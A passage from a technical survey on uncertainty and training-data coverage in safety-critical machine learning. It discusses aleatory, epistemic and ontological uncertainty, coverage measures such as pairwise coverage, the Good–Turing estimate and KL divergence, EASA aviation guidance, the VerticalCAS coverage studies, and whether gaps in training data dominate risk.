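In the noisy example, with night data permitted, the sample-reducible part is 0, the mechanism-reducible part is 0.53 bits, and there is no remainder. Engineers cannot tell from a single epistemic score whether to collect more data or different data.

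New data can even turn aleatory uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two fair coins lie under two hands, and a player has to predict the second. Knowing the first coin would not help, so if the first coin is the hidden quantity $J$, the uncertainty about the second is all aleatory. Now a friend who has seen both reveals only whether they match. The second coin still shows heads with probability one half, but knowing the first would settle the matter, so the mutual information has risen from 0 to 1 bit. Young gives an equivalent example and a formula that covers it:

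$$\text{reduction in epistemic uncertainty} = I(J; Z \mid D) - I(J; Z \mid Y, D)$$

Here $D$ is the existing data, $Z$ the new observation and $Y$ the outcome to predict. The first term is the information $Z$ gives about $J$, and the second is the information $Z$ would give about $J$ to someone who already knew $Y$. The friend's remark alone gives 0 bits about the first coin, but it gives 1 bit to someone who knows the second, so the reduction is 0 − 1 = −1 bit.

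When new data look the same for every value of $J$, as daytime labels do, the first term is always zero, so the epistemic part can only stay the same or grow. In a smoother example, Young found that it grew from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) as the number of training examples increased from 2 to 32.

If pressed, few researchers would defend the definition that Young attacks. Most would say that some data could, in principle, reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young replies that this concedes the point, because one then has to specify which data, and that common practice still assumes more data of the same kind. Kendall and Gal, for instance, tested their estimate by checking that it fell as the training set grew. In Young's example, an accurate estimate would fail that test. The criticism is weaker against programs that can choose their own inputs, as in Depeweg and colleagues'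 experiments. Such a program would request a night label, since only night labels carry information about $J$.

The example also shows a weakness in using disagreement between networks to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Young trained groups of eight small networks on the noisy version, using many simulated cases with different values of $J$. In this setting, the best prediction for a night label is one half, and every well-trained network learns to make it. As training progressed, the epistemic estimate fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats, while the true value stayed at 0.3681. The estimate would have matched the true value only if about half of the networks had predicted 0.1 and the others 0.9.

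Checking the probabilities against outcomes would not reveal the problem. If a predictor always gives label 1 a probability of one half at night, its probabilities match the outcomes, because label 1 occurs half of the time over many such cases.

Engineers usually train a pedestrian detector on one dataset, which many different networks can fit. Young gives an exact result only for linear models with more parameters than training examples. The variance between these models' predictions is proportional to the square of the scale of their random starting values, so doubling that scale quadruples the reported uncertainty even though the data are unchanged. In simulations with 60 parameters and 20 examples, the formula matched the observed variance with a median error of 1.9%. Real detectors are not linear, and engineers often stop training early, so this result can't be used to work out how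 wrong a particular detector's uncertainty score is.

### Whether two words are enough

Researchers disagree about whether the words "aleatory" and "epistemic" are still worth using. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that the popular definitions contradict each other. Suppose training has left only two equally plausible models of a coin, one in which it always lands heads and one in which it never does. The models disagree completely, so epistemic uncertainty measured by mutual information takes its highest possible value, 1 bit. Other researchers judge epistemic uncertainty by how many models remain plausible, so they would put it close to zero here. They would reserve the maximum for the case where every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, but the mutual information in that case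 is only 0.28 bits.

Definitions of aleatory uncertainty conflict too. If engineers fit a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error remains however much data they collect. Some researchers call this error aleatory because no straight line can remove it, while others call it epistemic because a curve could. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that engineers who label it aleatory may never try a curve. Their main concern is chatbots, where the boundary between the two kinds can move during a conversation, because a vague question is irreducibly ambiguous only until the chatbot asks what the user meant.

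Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier (2026) defend the distinction in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*. As Alamri and colleagues summarise the argument, the distinction's alleged failures are "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks", and the split is relative to a setup that states what may change, such as the amount of data, the features or the class of models. The same uncertainty can be aleatory in one setup and epistemic in another, just as a passenger can be at rest relative to a train and moving relative to the platform.

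This answer fully covers the example of the straight line and the curve. It works less well for the two models of a coin, because both sides can agree on the setup and still disagree about what to measure.

A different complaint is that researchers use the two words for too many things. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, separate how uncertain a model is, how much new data would reduce that uncertainty, how well the model predicts, and how widely real outcomes vary. They propose to start from the decision that somebody has to make. A loss function measures how badly each action turns out, and uncertainty is the loss that the decision-maker expects from the action that looks best on present beliefs. Squared error gives the variance, and logarithmic loss gives the entropy. The reducible part is the expected fall in uncertainty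 after unlimited further data:

$$\text{reducible part} = h[p_n] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[h[p_\infty]\big]$$

Here $p_n$ is the prediction after $n$ examples, $p_\infty$ is the prediction after unlimited further data, $h$ measures the uncertainty of a prediction, and $\pi$ is the policy for collecting the data. Calculating the reducible part requires choosing a loss, a learning method and a policy. This definition therefore works for Young's noiseless example, where the usual one fails. The reducible part there is 0 bits under a policy of collecting data only by day and 1 bit under a policy that includes the night.

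Bickford Smith and colleagues hold that the mutual information is only an estimate of this reduction, and can be a poor one. For the learner who finds every probability of heads equally plausible, the estimate is 0.28 bits. But unlimited tosses would not reduce the uncertainty about the next toss at all if the coin is fair, and would reduce it by a full bit if the coin has two heads.

Their own definition is hard to apply because nobody has unlimited data. They recommend instead estimating how much a realistic amount of data would reduce the uncertainty, but engineers then have to simulate data they have not yet collected. The simulation usually relies on the same model whose uncertainty they are trying to measure.

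Alamri and colleagues accept much of this but want the definition to cover resources besides data. They would ask of any uncertainty, "reducible by provision of which resource?", where the resource might also be computing time or a richer class of models. They tested this on an artificial problem with two inputs and a curved boundary between the classes. After training on 20,000 examples, networks with only one or two units in their inner layers were more uncertain than the true probabilities justified. More data would not have helped, so an engineer might have attributed the excess to noise, but it vanished as the researchers widened the networks. With only 200 examples, however, wide networks became overconfident and their predictions moved further from the truth.

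They also derive the measures of uncertainty from the chosen model and loss, instead of debating which measure is correct. Suppose the plausible probabilities that a pedestrian is present are spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85 for one image and from 0.3 to 0.7 for another. The variance is the same for both, but the mutual information is 0.030 nats for the first and 0.027 for the second. Neither measure is mistaken, because variance follows from squared loss and mutual information from logarithmic loss.

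Where the line falls then depends on the choice of loss, but that choice does not settle the argument about the two models of a coin. Under every loss in Alamri and colleagues' framework, two models that are certain of opposite outcomes disagree more than an even spread of models does, so researchers who judge epistemic uncertainty by counting plausible models will still object.

All these authors agree with Young that an uncertainty is reducible only by some particular means. They disagree about whether "epistemic" and "aleatory" are still good names once the means is stated. For safety analysis, Sale and colleagues' position is the most practical, because engineers already organise their work around the two words and the alternatives mostly offer more exact ways to describe the setup. A score labelled only "aleatory" would not meet Sale and colleagues' standard, because it leaves out the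 setup.

### Things the model leaves out

A setup can list only what somebody has thought of. In Young's example, the analyst knows that a hidden bit exists and gives each value a probability of one half. An analyst who had never thought of the bit and assumed that every night label is 0 would report no uncertainty, but would have an even chance of being wrong about each one.

Gansch and Adee (2020), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, call this kind of ignorance *ontological uncertainty*, also known as an unknown unknown. They define it as "complete ignorance in the model of a relevant aspect of the system" and developed the idea for automated driving.

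Whether uncertainty is aleatory can depend on the model, as an example of a universe with two planets shows. One model applies Newton's laws to the planets' starting positions and velocities and calculates every later position exactly. Another uses repeated observations to give only the probability of finding a planet in each region of space. A planet's position is certain in the Newtonian model and subject to aleatory uncertainty in the statistical one, although the planets are the same.

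Each model also has epistemic uncertainty. The statistical model's probabilities are only approximate because they come from a finite number of observations. The Newtonian model treats the planets as points, so it becomes inaccurate if they are uneven bodies. Astronomers then see the planets move in a way that neither model predicts, because a third planet is pulling on them. Astronomers have to add the third planet to the models, because measuring the two known planets more precisely would not solve the problem.

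Gansch and Adee keep this category separate because it needs different remedies. Carmakers can avoid some unknowns by restricting the operational design domain and discover others by monitoring cars after release. Redundant sensors and uncertainty scores are much less useful, because designers can base them only on what they already know.

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026), an essay whose prose a language model wrote under the author's direction, describes how error bars can mislead people who rely on them. Whatever a model leaves out never enters the calculation, so it does not make the error bars wider. Fauriat's examples include financial risk models before 2008, which did not give a wide range for mortgages failing together across distant regions, because they did not contain that scenario.

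Gansch and Adee admit that the line between ontological and epistemic uncertainty is blurred. As a rule of thumb, they treat an inaccurate model as an epistemic problem and an incorrect one as an ontological problem, and they take surprise at new behaviour as a sign that the model is incorrect. Their planet example shows that this rule does not reliably separate the two. They count uneven mass within the planets as epistemic, but a modeller who had never considered it could be as surprised by its effects as by those of a third planet. Once an astronomer suspects a third planet, its mass and position become ordinary epistemic unknowns.

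People can discover a third planet, so uncertainty about its existence also fits the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty. Ontological uncertainty is therefore best understood as the part of epistemic uncertainty that the model does not yet represent. The separate name is still useful because a score calculated from the model cannot include this part.

### Stating what may change

Before calling an error irreducible, an analyst should state which of four things may change: the data, the sensors, the model or the rest of the system. In an invented example, a detector misses 30 of every 1,000 pedestrians at dusk. The engineers make five changes one after another and keep each of them:

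| Change | Misses remaining per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| More images from the same roads | 26 |
| Images from roads missing from the first set | 19 |
| A larger network | 15 |
| A heat sensor beside the camera | 6 |
| A lower speed at dusk | 4 |

Engineers who can only collect more images from the same roads would call 26 of the misses irreducible, if they had enough images to show that the number had stopped falling. If they could make all five changes, they would call at most 4 of them irreducible. The two statements are compatible as long as each includes its conditions.

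The lower speed helps without changing the detector. SMIRK starts checking images four seconds before a predicted collision, so halving the speed halves the distance at that moment and makes the pedestrian look roughly twice as tall in the image.

The order of the changes affects how many misses each one seems to remove. If the engineers had tried a larger network first, on the original images, it might have made the results worse, as wide networks did with 200 examples in Alamri and colleagues' experiment. The engineers should therefore record the changes and their order, so that a later team with a new sensor or more data knows which of the remaining misses to re-examine.

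## What it means for training data to cover the input space

Engineers need to know what their current images contain before they can judge whether more would help. *Coverage* is the degree to which a dataset contains examples from every relevant part of the input space. Engineers should state how they measure it, because people use the word in at least four senses and a dataset can have good coverage in one sense but poor coverage in another.

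### Four meanings of coverage

The strictest meaning is nearness: every possible input has a training example close to it. If $d$ measures the distance between two inputs and $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are the training inputs, engineers choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and require

$$\min_{i} d(x, x_i) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}$$

Training data is *complete* if it includes an example of every combination of the conditions engineers have listed, such as light and road surface. It is *representative* if each situation is as common in the data as it is in operation, which is harder to check. A safety analyst may also want a minimum number of examples of each dangerous situation, however rare it is.

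Suppose a braking car meets pedestrians in four combinations of light and road surface, and engineers assemble two datasets of 10,000 images:

| | Day, dry | Day, wet | Dusk, dry | Dusk, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters on the road | 90% | 8% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Images in the proportional dataset | 9,000 | 800 | 190 | 10 |
| Images in the equal dataset | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

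Both datasets are complete, but only the proportional one is representative. If a wet road at dusk is the most dangerous combination, the proportional dataset's ten images of it are too few. Engineers need about 300 independent test images with no misses to show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians in a given situation. The equal dataset has more than enough images of each combination for this. But if every image in both datasets shows an adult, neither has an example near an image of a child, and the table does not show this gap.

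A representative dataset can still be incomplete. If one encounter in 1,000 happens on a wet road at dusk, a random sample of 1,000 encounters has a 37% chance of including none.

The proportions of different inputs in a dataset matter most when engineers use the data to estimate how well a detector works. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the program's accuracy there would be 90.7%. Either tester could have found this figure by weighting the separate accuracies for cats and dogs by the real proportions.

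Weighting lets engineers collect extra images of dangerous situations and still estimate the overall accuracy. It does not make the estimate for a small group more precise. If the measured accuracy on 100 dogs is 85%, the 95% interval extends about seven percentage points on each side.

### Counting combinations

Completeness requires far more data as the number of conditions grows. If engineers divide each axis of the input space into ten cells, three axes give 1,000 cells and ten axes give 10 billion. A million examples could fill at most 0.01% of the 10 billion cells.

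Combinations of named conditions multiply in the same way. Ten conditions with five values each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 full combinations. Software testers often settle for *pairwise coverage*, where every pair of values from two different conditions appears together at least once. There are 45 ways to choose two conditions and 25 pairs of values for each, so there are 1,125 pairs in total. Since each example contains 45 pairs, a few dozen well-chosen examples can include them all. Covering every triple would mean including 120 × 125 = 15,000 of them.

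A smaller case shows what pairwise coverage leaves out. Four images are enough to cover all pairs of three yes-or-no conditions:

| Image | Dark clothes | Low sun | Wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of answers, but no image shows a person in dark clothes on a wet road in low sun. A detector that fails only when all three conditions occur together would pass on every image. The gap between covering pairs and covering triples widens with more conditions. In the ten-condition problem, each example contains 120 triples, so forty examples contain at most 4,800 of the 15,000 possible triples, and at least 68% never occur.

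Testers accept this in ordinary software because they expect most bugs to depend on one or two conditions. That expectation is less justified for a learned component, since nobody wrote its rules and its errors may depend on many features at once. Wiesbrock adds that combinatorial test sets do not reflect how often conditions occur. A detector's success rate on forty such images therefore does not estimate its success rate on the road.

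Real driving data are also very unevenly spread. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, searched part of NuPlan, a public collection of driving records, for nine patterns such as approaching an intersection or driving on a roundabout. In the Singapore data, the car was on a straight road in 116,838 snapshots and on a roundabout in 287. In Boston, the figures were 50,826 and 50. The snapshots are half a second apart, so a car that spends ten seconds on a roundabout contributes about 20, and the 287 might come from as few as 15 trips.

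Another 5,457 snapshots from Singapore and 1,618 from Boston matched none of the nine patterns. In one of them, the car seems to be in a parking lot. Braat and colleagues could count these snapshots because their software labelled them "unknown". A completeness score based only on the listed patterns would have left them out.

### Situations the sample never contained

Suppose a particular situation occurs in one encounter in 10 million. The chance that a million independent encounters do not include it is

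$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$$

so it is absent about 90% of the time. Engineers would need about 30 million encounters for a 95% chance of recording it even once.

One such situation hardly affects the prediction risk, but there may be many of them. If 100,000 situations each occur once in 10 million encounters, together they make up 1% of all encounters. After a million encounters, about 90,500 of them are still missing from the data, and the chance that the next encounter is one of these is about 0.9%. With ten times as much data, that chance would still be 0.37%.

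Engineers do not know how many rare situations exist, but they can estimate the total probability of the missing ones. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The *Good–Turing estimate* is

$$\hat{M} = \frac{N_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of independent observations, $N_1$ is the number of kinds of situation observed exactly once, and $\hat{M}$ is the estimated probability that the next observation is of a kind not yet seen. If engineers sort 10,000 encounters into kinds and find 120 kinds with a single encounter, they should expect about 1.2% of future encounters to be of a new kind.

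An encounter in the dataset would have been new to someone who had seen all the others if and only if it is the only one of its kind. This is true of 120 of the 10,000 encounters, so the next encounter should be of a new kind with a probability of about 1.2%.

The estimate also works for the 100,000 rare situations. About 9,050 of them turn up exactly once in a million encounters. If all other situations are common enough to turn up many times, the estimate is 9,050/1,000,000, or about 0.9%, which matches the true figure.

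The estimate depends on how finely the engineers sort situations into kinds. If "pedestrian at dusk" counts as one kind, few kinds will occur only once. If they also record clothing, posture and background, almost every encounter will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. A sensible sorting separates situations only where the detector might behave differently, and deciding where that is requires judgement.

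The observations must also be independent. A camera that records one strange encounter at ten images a second for four seconds produces 40 images of it. A program that counts images will not treat the encounter as something seen once, so its estimate of how often something new happens will be too low. Engineers should count encounters instead. The observations must also come from the same source as future ones, because recordings made only by day contain no information about how often something new happens at night.

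$\hat{M}$ measures how often new situations occur, not how dangerous they are. A car may meet an unfamiliar billboard far more often than a person lying in the road.

### Whether examples on either side are enough

Counting cells may exaggerate the problem, because real inputs occupy a small and structured part of the input space. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static, which a road camera will never record. If ten measured quantities all depend on three underlying ones, such as distance, brightness and viewing angle, about 1,000 cells matter rather than 10 billion. A network might then fill the gaps by interpolating between the examples on either side.

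In many dimensions, however, new inputs rarely lie between the training examples. To do so, an input must at least fall within the training examples' range on every measurement. With 1,000 training examples, a new value of one measurement falls outside their range with probability 2/1,001. If the measurements are independent, a new input stays within range on all of them 99.4% of the time with three measurements, but only about 14% of the time with 1,000 measurements. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so this calculation overstates the problem for images. Even so, a network that does well on new images is probably doing more than interpolating between training images.

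An input can lie between training examples without being covered by them. Gu and Easwaran (2019), in *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS*, trained a network to reproduce a wave from 40 points with inputs between 0 and 5 and another 10 with inputs between 10 and 15. Its predictions were very poor for inputs between 5 and 10, where the training data didn't show how the wave behaved.

Interpolation is safe if neither the truth nor the prediction can change much over the gap. Let $f(x)$ be the true value, $h(x)$ the prediction and $x_i$ the nearest training example. If $f$ and $h$ can change by at most $L_f$ and $L_h$ per unit of distance between inputs, then

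$$|h(x) - f(x)| \le |h(x_i) - f(x_i)| + (L_h + L_f)\, d(x, x_i)$$

Suppose a network estimates how far away a pedestrian is in a new image, and its error on the nearest training image is 0.5 metres. If the new image is 0.25 units from that training image, and the estimate and the true distance can each change by at most 2 metres per unit between images, the error on the new image is at most 0.5 + (2 + 2) × 0.25 = 1.5 metres.

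Engineers can sometimes calculate $L_h$ from the network, but they rarely know $L_f$. For yes-or-no labels, no finite $L_f$ exists, because the right answer jumps from "no pedestrian" to "pedestrian" somewhere. Two nearly identical images can lie on opposite sides of that jump, for example when one shows a post and the other a thin person standing in its place.

Experiments on whether accuracy falls where training examples are scarce give mixed results. Gu and Easwaran wrote a program that divides the input space into boxes and scores each box by how densely the training examples fill it. They then compared the accuracy of a neural network's high-confidence predictions in higher-scoring and lower-scoring boxes. In diagnosing breast tumours, the network was right 91.6% of the time in the higher-scoring boxes and 82.1% in the others, although its average confidence was at least 98% in both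 groups. In steering a small robot, its accuracy was nearly the same in both, at 92.5% and 92.1%.

Braat and colleagues trained a path planner for a car on the Singapore data and tested it in Boston. They gave each scene a score that rose with the number of similar training scenes and fell with the scene's complexity. The correlation between this score and the planner's errors was only about −0.1, so the score accounted for about 1% of the variation. In one low-scoring scene, the planner correctly kept the car stopped behind another vehicle. The score mixes coverage with complexity, and nine patterns describe a road scene crudely, so a different measure might have predicted errors better.

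An empty cell is therefore a reason to test the detector there, not proof that it will fail. The objection from structure is a good one for ordinary driving, where examples are plentiful and engineers can check that the detector handles the gaps. It is weaker for rare combinations, because engineers have too little data to show that the structure found elsewhere still holds. Gu and Easwaran acknowledge in a footnote that if the training data are representative, few inputs in operation will come from sparse boxes. Such inputs would then be rare, but this would not reduce the harm done by each error.

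### What the European aviation regulator asks for

Aviation has some of the most detailed official guidance on coverage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published it in March 2024, in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. Companies seeking approval for a learned component should define the parameters of its operational design domain, their ranges and how they depend on each other. They should then write requirements for their data, including completeness, representativeness and the independence of the training, validation and test datasets.

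EASA suggests assessing the data's completeness by dividing the input space into boxes, with finer divisions for parameters that need them, and counting the data points in each box. It warns that this usually takes extensive expert work, partly because reliable information about how often events occur in the domain is hard to get.

For representativeness, companies following the guidance should verify that the data were "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently sampled". The wording is confusing because a uniform distribution is right only if all conditions are equally common, so the actual requirement seems to be the part in brackets. Standard statistical tests can check simple parameters such as altitude or time of day. EASA thinks such checks may be too shallow for images, since nobody can list every possible background. One suggestion is a program that tests whether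 a whole dataset comes from the intended distribution. The company would have to show that this program accepts suitable datasets and rejects unsuitable ones.

Two further objectives concern testing. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), one is to confirm that the test data cover the whole operational design domain, and the other anticipates pairwise coverage of its parameters. The guidance sets no numerical threshold for representativeness, so a company must propose and defend one. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a two-year research project, includes a grid for choosing methods to check both properties.

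This is guidance and not yet binding law. In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA (2026) lists two later documents that are still proposals. One is a set of detailed specifications from November 2025 that responds to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. The other is a third issue of the concept paper, released in June 2026, which adds more kinds of AI and more highly automated operations.

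### Coverage of a collision-avoidance system

Engineers at the German Aerospace Center have tried to turn the completeness requirement into a number. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, studied VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. It has five inputs, which they divided as follows:

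| Input | Range | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine possibilities | 9 |

Multiplying the last column gives 55,296,000 combinations. The other aircraft flew level in all their simulations, so they gave its vertical speed a single cell. They also ignored the previous advice because it does not describe the positions of the aircraft. This left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations.

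Next, they removed combinations that they judged could not lead to a near collision, which they define as passing within 100 feet vertically. An aircraft with a top vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, can get that close within $\tau$ seconds only if the altitude difference in feet is now at most

$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min(1500,\; 100 + 53.3\,\tau)$$

Ten seconds before the closest approach, for example, the limit is 633 feet. They also dropped every combination in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416.

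The team had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, about ten times the number of cells before the removals. These rows filled 6,455 of the 192,000 original cells, or 3.36%. They filled 2,001 of the 76,416 cells that remained after the removals, or 2.62%. So the team later judged more than two thirds of the filled cells harmless. One likely reason is that the simulated aircraft followed the system's advice about 30 seconds before the closest approach and were already separating in much of the recording.

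Stefani and colleagues point out that nobody had designed these simulations for coverage. The more useful result is the list of 74,415 empty cells, because a program can turn each one into a new simulation. Carmakers who need photographs of real roads cannot fill gaps as easily.

They also state that their reduction discards no safety-relevant combination, which seems too strong. The limit on altitude is sound, because it follows from the aircraft's top speed. But the previous advice is an input to the system, so a single row can fill a cell while eight of the nine possible values of that input remain untested. Removing cases where the aircraft are separating is also questionable. If an aircraft is below another and descending, wrong advice to climb could send it back towards the danger, and a coverage test that skips such cells would not require anyone to check for that error.

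A cell counts as covered once it contains a single row, which means only that somebody ran the system there. The advice may have been wrong, so the team calls coverage necessary but not sufficient.

The companion study, *Coverage-Driven Verification*, examined the representativeness of data from the same series of simulations, one input at a time and with somewhat different ranges. The recorded altitudes filled 89.65% of 100 cells, and the times to closest approach filled all of their cells. These figures are much higher than 3.36% because they don't measure combinations of inputs. A dataset can include every altitude and every vertical speed and still lack most pairs of the two.

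To compare the data with the intended distribution, Stefani and colleagues used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the intended share of cell $x$ and $Q(x)$ is its share in the data. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If half of all driving should be at night but only 10% of the data is, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. On the team's proposed scale, 0.5 or more is a failure.

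The times to closest approach matched their intended distribution almost perfectly, scoring 0.0002. The altitudes scored 1.04 and failed. Most of the recorded altitudes were within 500 feet of the other aircraft, while their intended distribution was a broad bell curve across the whole range. The altitude data were therefore fairly complete, filling nearly nine tenths of their cells, but not representative of the intended distribution.

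The result depends on the measure used. A second measure, Cramér's V, gave the same altitudes a "good" rating. The divergence is much more sensitive to empty cells, which the team treated as containing one millionth of the data to avoid dividing by zero. In the driving example, a dataset with no night images would have a divergence of 6.2. A third measure, the chi-squared test, was useless here because with so many rows it detects even trivial differences. It rejected the times to closest approach despite their near-perfect match.

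Whether the data passes the coverage test also depends on the target distribution. The team chose the bell curve using expert judgement and acknowledges that aircraft in real encounters may cluster at similar altitudes, much as they do in the data. Until someone compares the simulations with recorded flights, the failure could be due to the assumed curve as easily as to the data.

### Describing how often conditions occur

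An operational design domain usually lists the permitted conditions but not how often each occurs. "Country roads in daylight, dry or wet" doesn't specify whether one road in two is wet or one in fifty, so nobody can use it to check whether a dataset is representative. Wiesbrock proposes adding probabilities to the list and shows how to do this for a train that must detect obstacles on the track.

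Probabilities for conditions are hard to specify because the conditions depend on each other. Suppose fog, season, time of day and terrain each have five possible values. If fog depends on the other three, a complete table of its probabilities needs 125 rows with four independent probabilities each, or 500 numbers. Every new condition would change the table. Wiesbrock asks experts only for the overall frequency of each condition and a rule for how it varies with the others, such as lower temperatures in winter. An algorithm then calculates the full set of probabilities.

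Engineers can draw representative test cases from the result, calculate how many they need for a given level of confidence, compare their training data with the result, and use it to reweight old test results. All of these uses depend on the experts' frequencies, which are probably least reliable for rare situations.

A representative sample also has to be very large to test rare situations. If a wet road at dusk makes up 0.1% of encounters, engineers would have to draw about 300,000 test cases to get 300 with those conditions. They can use fewer cases by drawing extra ones from the dangerous combinations and using the probabilities to correct the overall estimate.

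Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, take a different approach and derive the domain from recorded operation instead of expert lists. Around each recorded condition, their method places a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 further away. With $\alpha_i(x)$ for the value of the $i$-th function at condition $x$, the degree to which $x$ belongs to the domain is

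$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \big(1-\alpha_1(x)\big)\big(1-\alpha_2(x)\big)\cdots\big(1-\alpha_N(x)\big)$$

Two nearby records with values of 0.5 and 0.4 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. If this exceeds a chosen threshold, the condition counts as inside the domain. The 0.7 is not the probability that the condition will occur. The method first merges repeated records, so a condition that pilots met a thousand times counts the same as one they met once. It can therefore help assess whether a condition is near the recorded data, but not whether the data are representative.

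Engineers should be careful about using a domain derived from a dataset to judge how well that dataset covers the input space. Every condition in the domain is close to a recorded one by construction, so the data will appear to cover it well no matter how much of the real world they miss. A fairer check would compare the derived domain with an expert's list of conditions or another operator's records, and examine the conditions that appear in only one of the two.

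## Whether gaps in the training data are the main source of risk

A coverage test can list thousands of empty cells, but the list does not show how much harm they will cause. Engineers who want to spend most of their effort on filling such gaps need grounds for thinking that most of the risk comes from them. An argument for this view has four premises:

1. Training data specify how a learned component behaves.
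2. Where data are missing, the component's output depends on assumptions built into the learning method.
3. The input space of a cyber-physical system is too large for a dataset to cover.
4. Harm is concentrated in rare situations, which are the ones a dataset is most likely to lack.

The conclusion is that gaps in the training data are the main source of risk.

### Who supports which premise

The first premise comes from the National Academies committee, which writes that the correct functioning of a learned component "is specified by its data". Varshney and Alemzadeh come close to it only in a passing remark that data drive the behaviour of such systems as much as the software does.

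They explicitly state the second premise, that a learned function depends entirely on *inductive bias* where it has no examples. Inductive bias is the preference for some functions over others that engineers build in when they choose a learning method. One example they give is a program that predicts which IBM employees will resign. If the data contain one employee in Australia who has gone 17 years without a promotion, and nobody similar, the program has to rely almost entirely on its inductive bias.

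A classifier's confidence is a poor warning of gaps in its training data. Classifiers usually report low confidence near the boundary between two answers and high confidence far from it. But where there are no examples, inductive bias alone may determine where the boundary runs, so Varshney and Alemzadeh call the distance from it "fairly meaningless". They propose that a person check every rare combination of features. There is time to do this for an employee's file, but not when a car is four seconds from a pedestrian.

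On the third premise, they write that in cyber-physical systems "very large outcome spaces prevent even mild coverage". The National Academies committee makes the same point about inputs, noting that nobody can collect every camera image in combination with every possible set of laser distance measurements. It adds that new things, such as new kinds of vehicle, keep appearing within the operational design domain, so a dataset that covers the domain today may not cover it next year. A program that looks for novelty may also miss a new object that differs from the known ones in a way that never varied in its training data.

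Support for the fourth premise is weaker. Varshney and Alemzadeh say that harmful outcomes "often occur in regimes and operating conditions that are unexpected or undetermined". They cite surgical robots, whose safety incidents often result from a combination of instrument malfunctions, the surgeon's actions and the patient's medical history. Robots that learn surgical skills often train on a few selected tasks performed by experts, so their data would contain few such combinations. But a situation that designers did not expect may still be common in use, and harmful outcomes could often occur in unexpected conditions without most of them occurring there.

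Neither source concludes that gaps in the training data are the main source of risk. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not rank gaps against other causes of harm. The committee lists gaps, neglect of uncommon cases, spurious correlations and annotation errors as four reasons why trained vision systems make mistakes, but does not rank them.

### The comparison the argument leaves out

The four premises support the claim that gaps cause some of the risk. To show that gaps cause most of it, one also has to estimate the risk from situations that the data do cover. Let $g$ be the share of encounters that fall into gaps, $p$ the probability of failure in an encounter, and $c$ the average cost of a failure. Gaps account for more than half of the risk only if

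$$g \, p_{\text{gap}} \, c_{\text{gap}} > (1-g)\, p_{\text{covered}} \, c_{\text{covered}}$$

If 1% of encounters fall into gaps in the training data and failures are equally harmful everywhere, the detector must fail more than 99 times as often in the gaps for them to be the main source of risk. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in familiar situations would have to miss about one in ten in unfamiliar ones. That rate is believable for a person lying in the road, but less so for a person in an unfamiliar coat. If failures in the gaps are three times as harmful, the failure rate there only has to be more than 33 times as high. If the engineers collected no images at night and a fifth of encounters happen at night, it only has to be more than four times as high, even when failures are equally harmful.

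Measured factors can be far below 99. In Gu and Easwaran's tumour and robot experiments, confident predictions were at most about twice as likely to be wrong where training examples were sparse. Those regions may have contained some examples, so the factor could be much larger for a situation absent from the training data. Still, a team cannot assume a factor of 99, but it can estimate its own by testing the detector on staged or simulated examples of missing situations.

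### Failures where data are plentiful

If training data specify a component's behaviour, that specification can be wrong as well as incomplete. Annotators usually draw a box around each object in an image and label it, and they sometimes miss an object or choose the wrong label. Suppose 1,000 test images each show one pedestrian, and the annotators overlooked 20 of the pedestrians, mostly small figures at the roadside. A detector trained on labels from the same annotators may learn to overlook such figures too. If it misses the same 20 and finds the other 980, it agrees with every label, so its measured miss rate is zero although the true rate is 2%.

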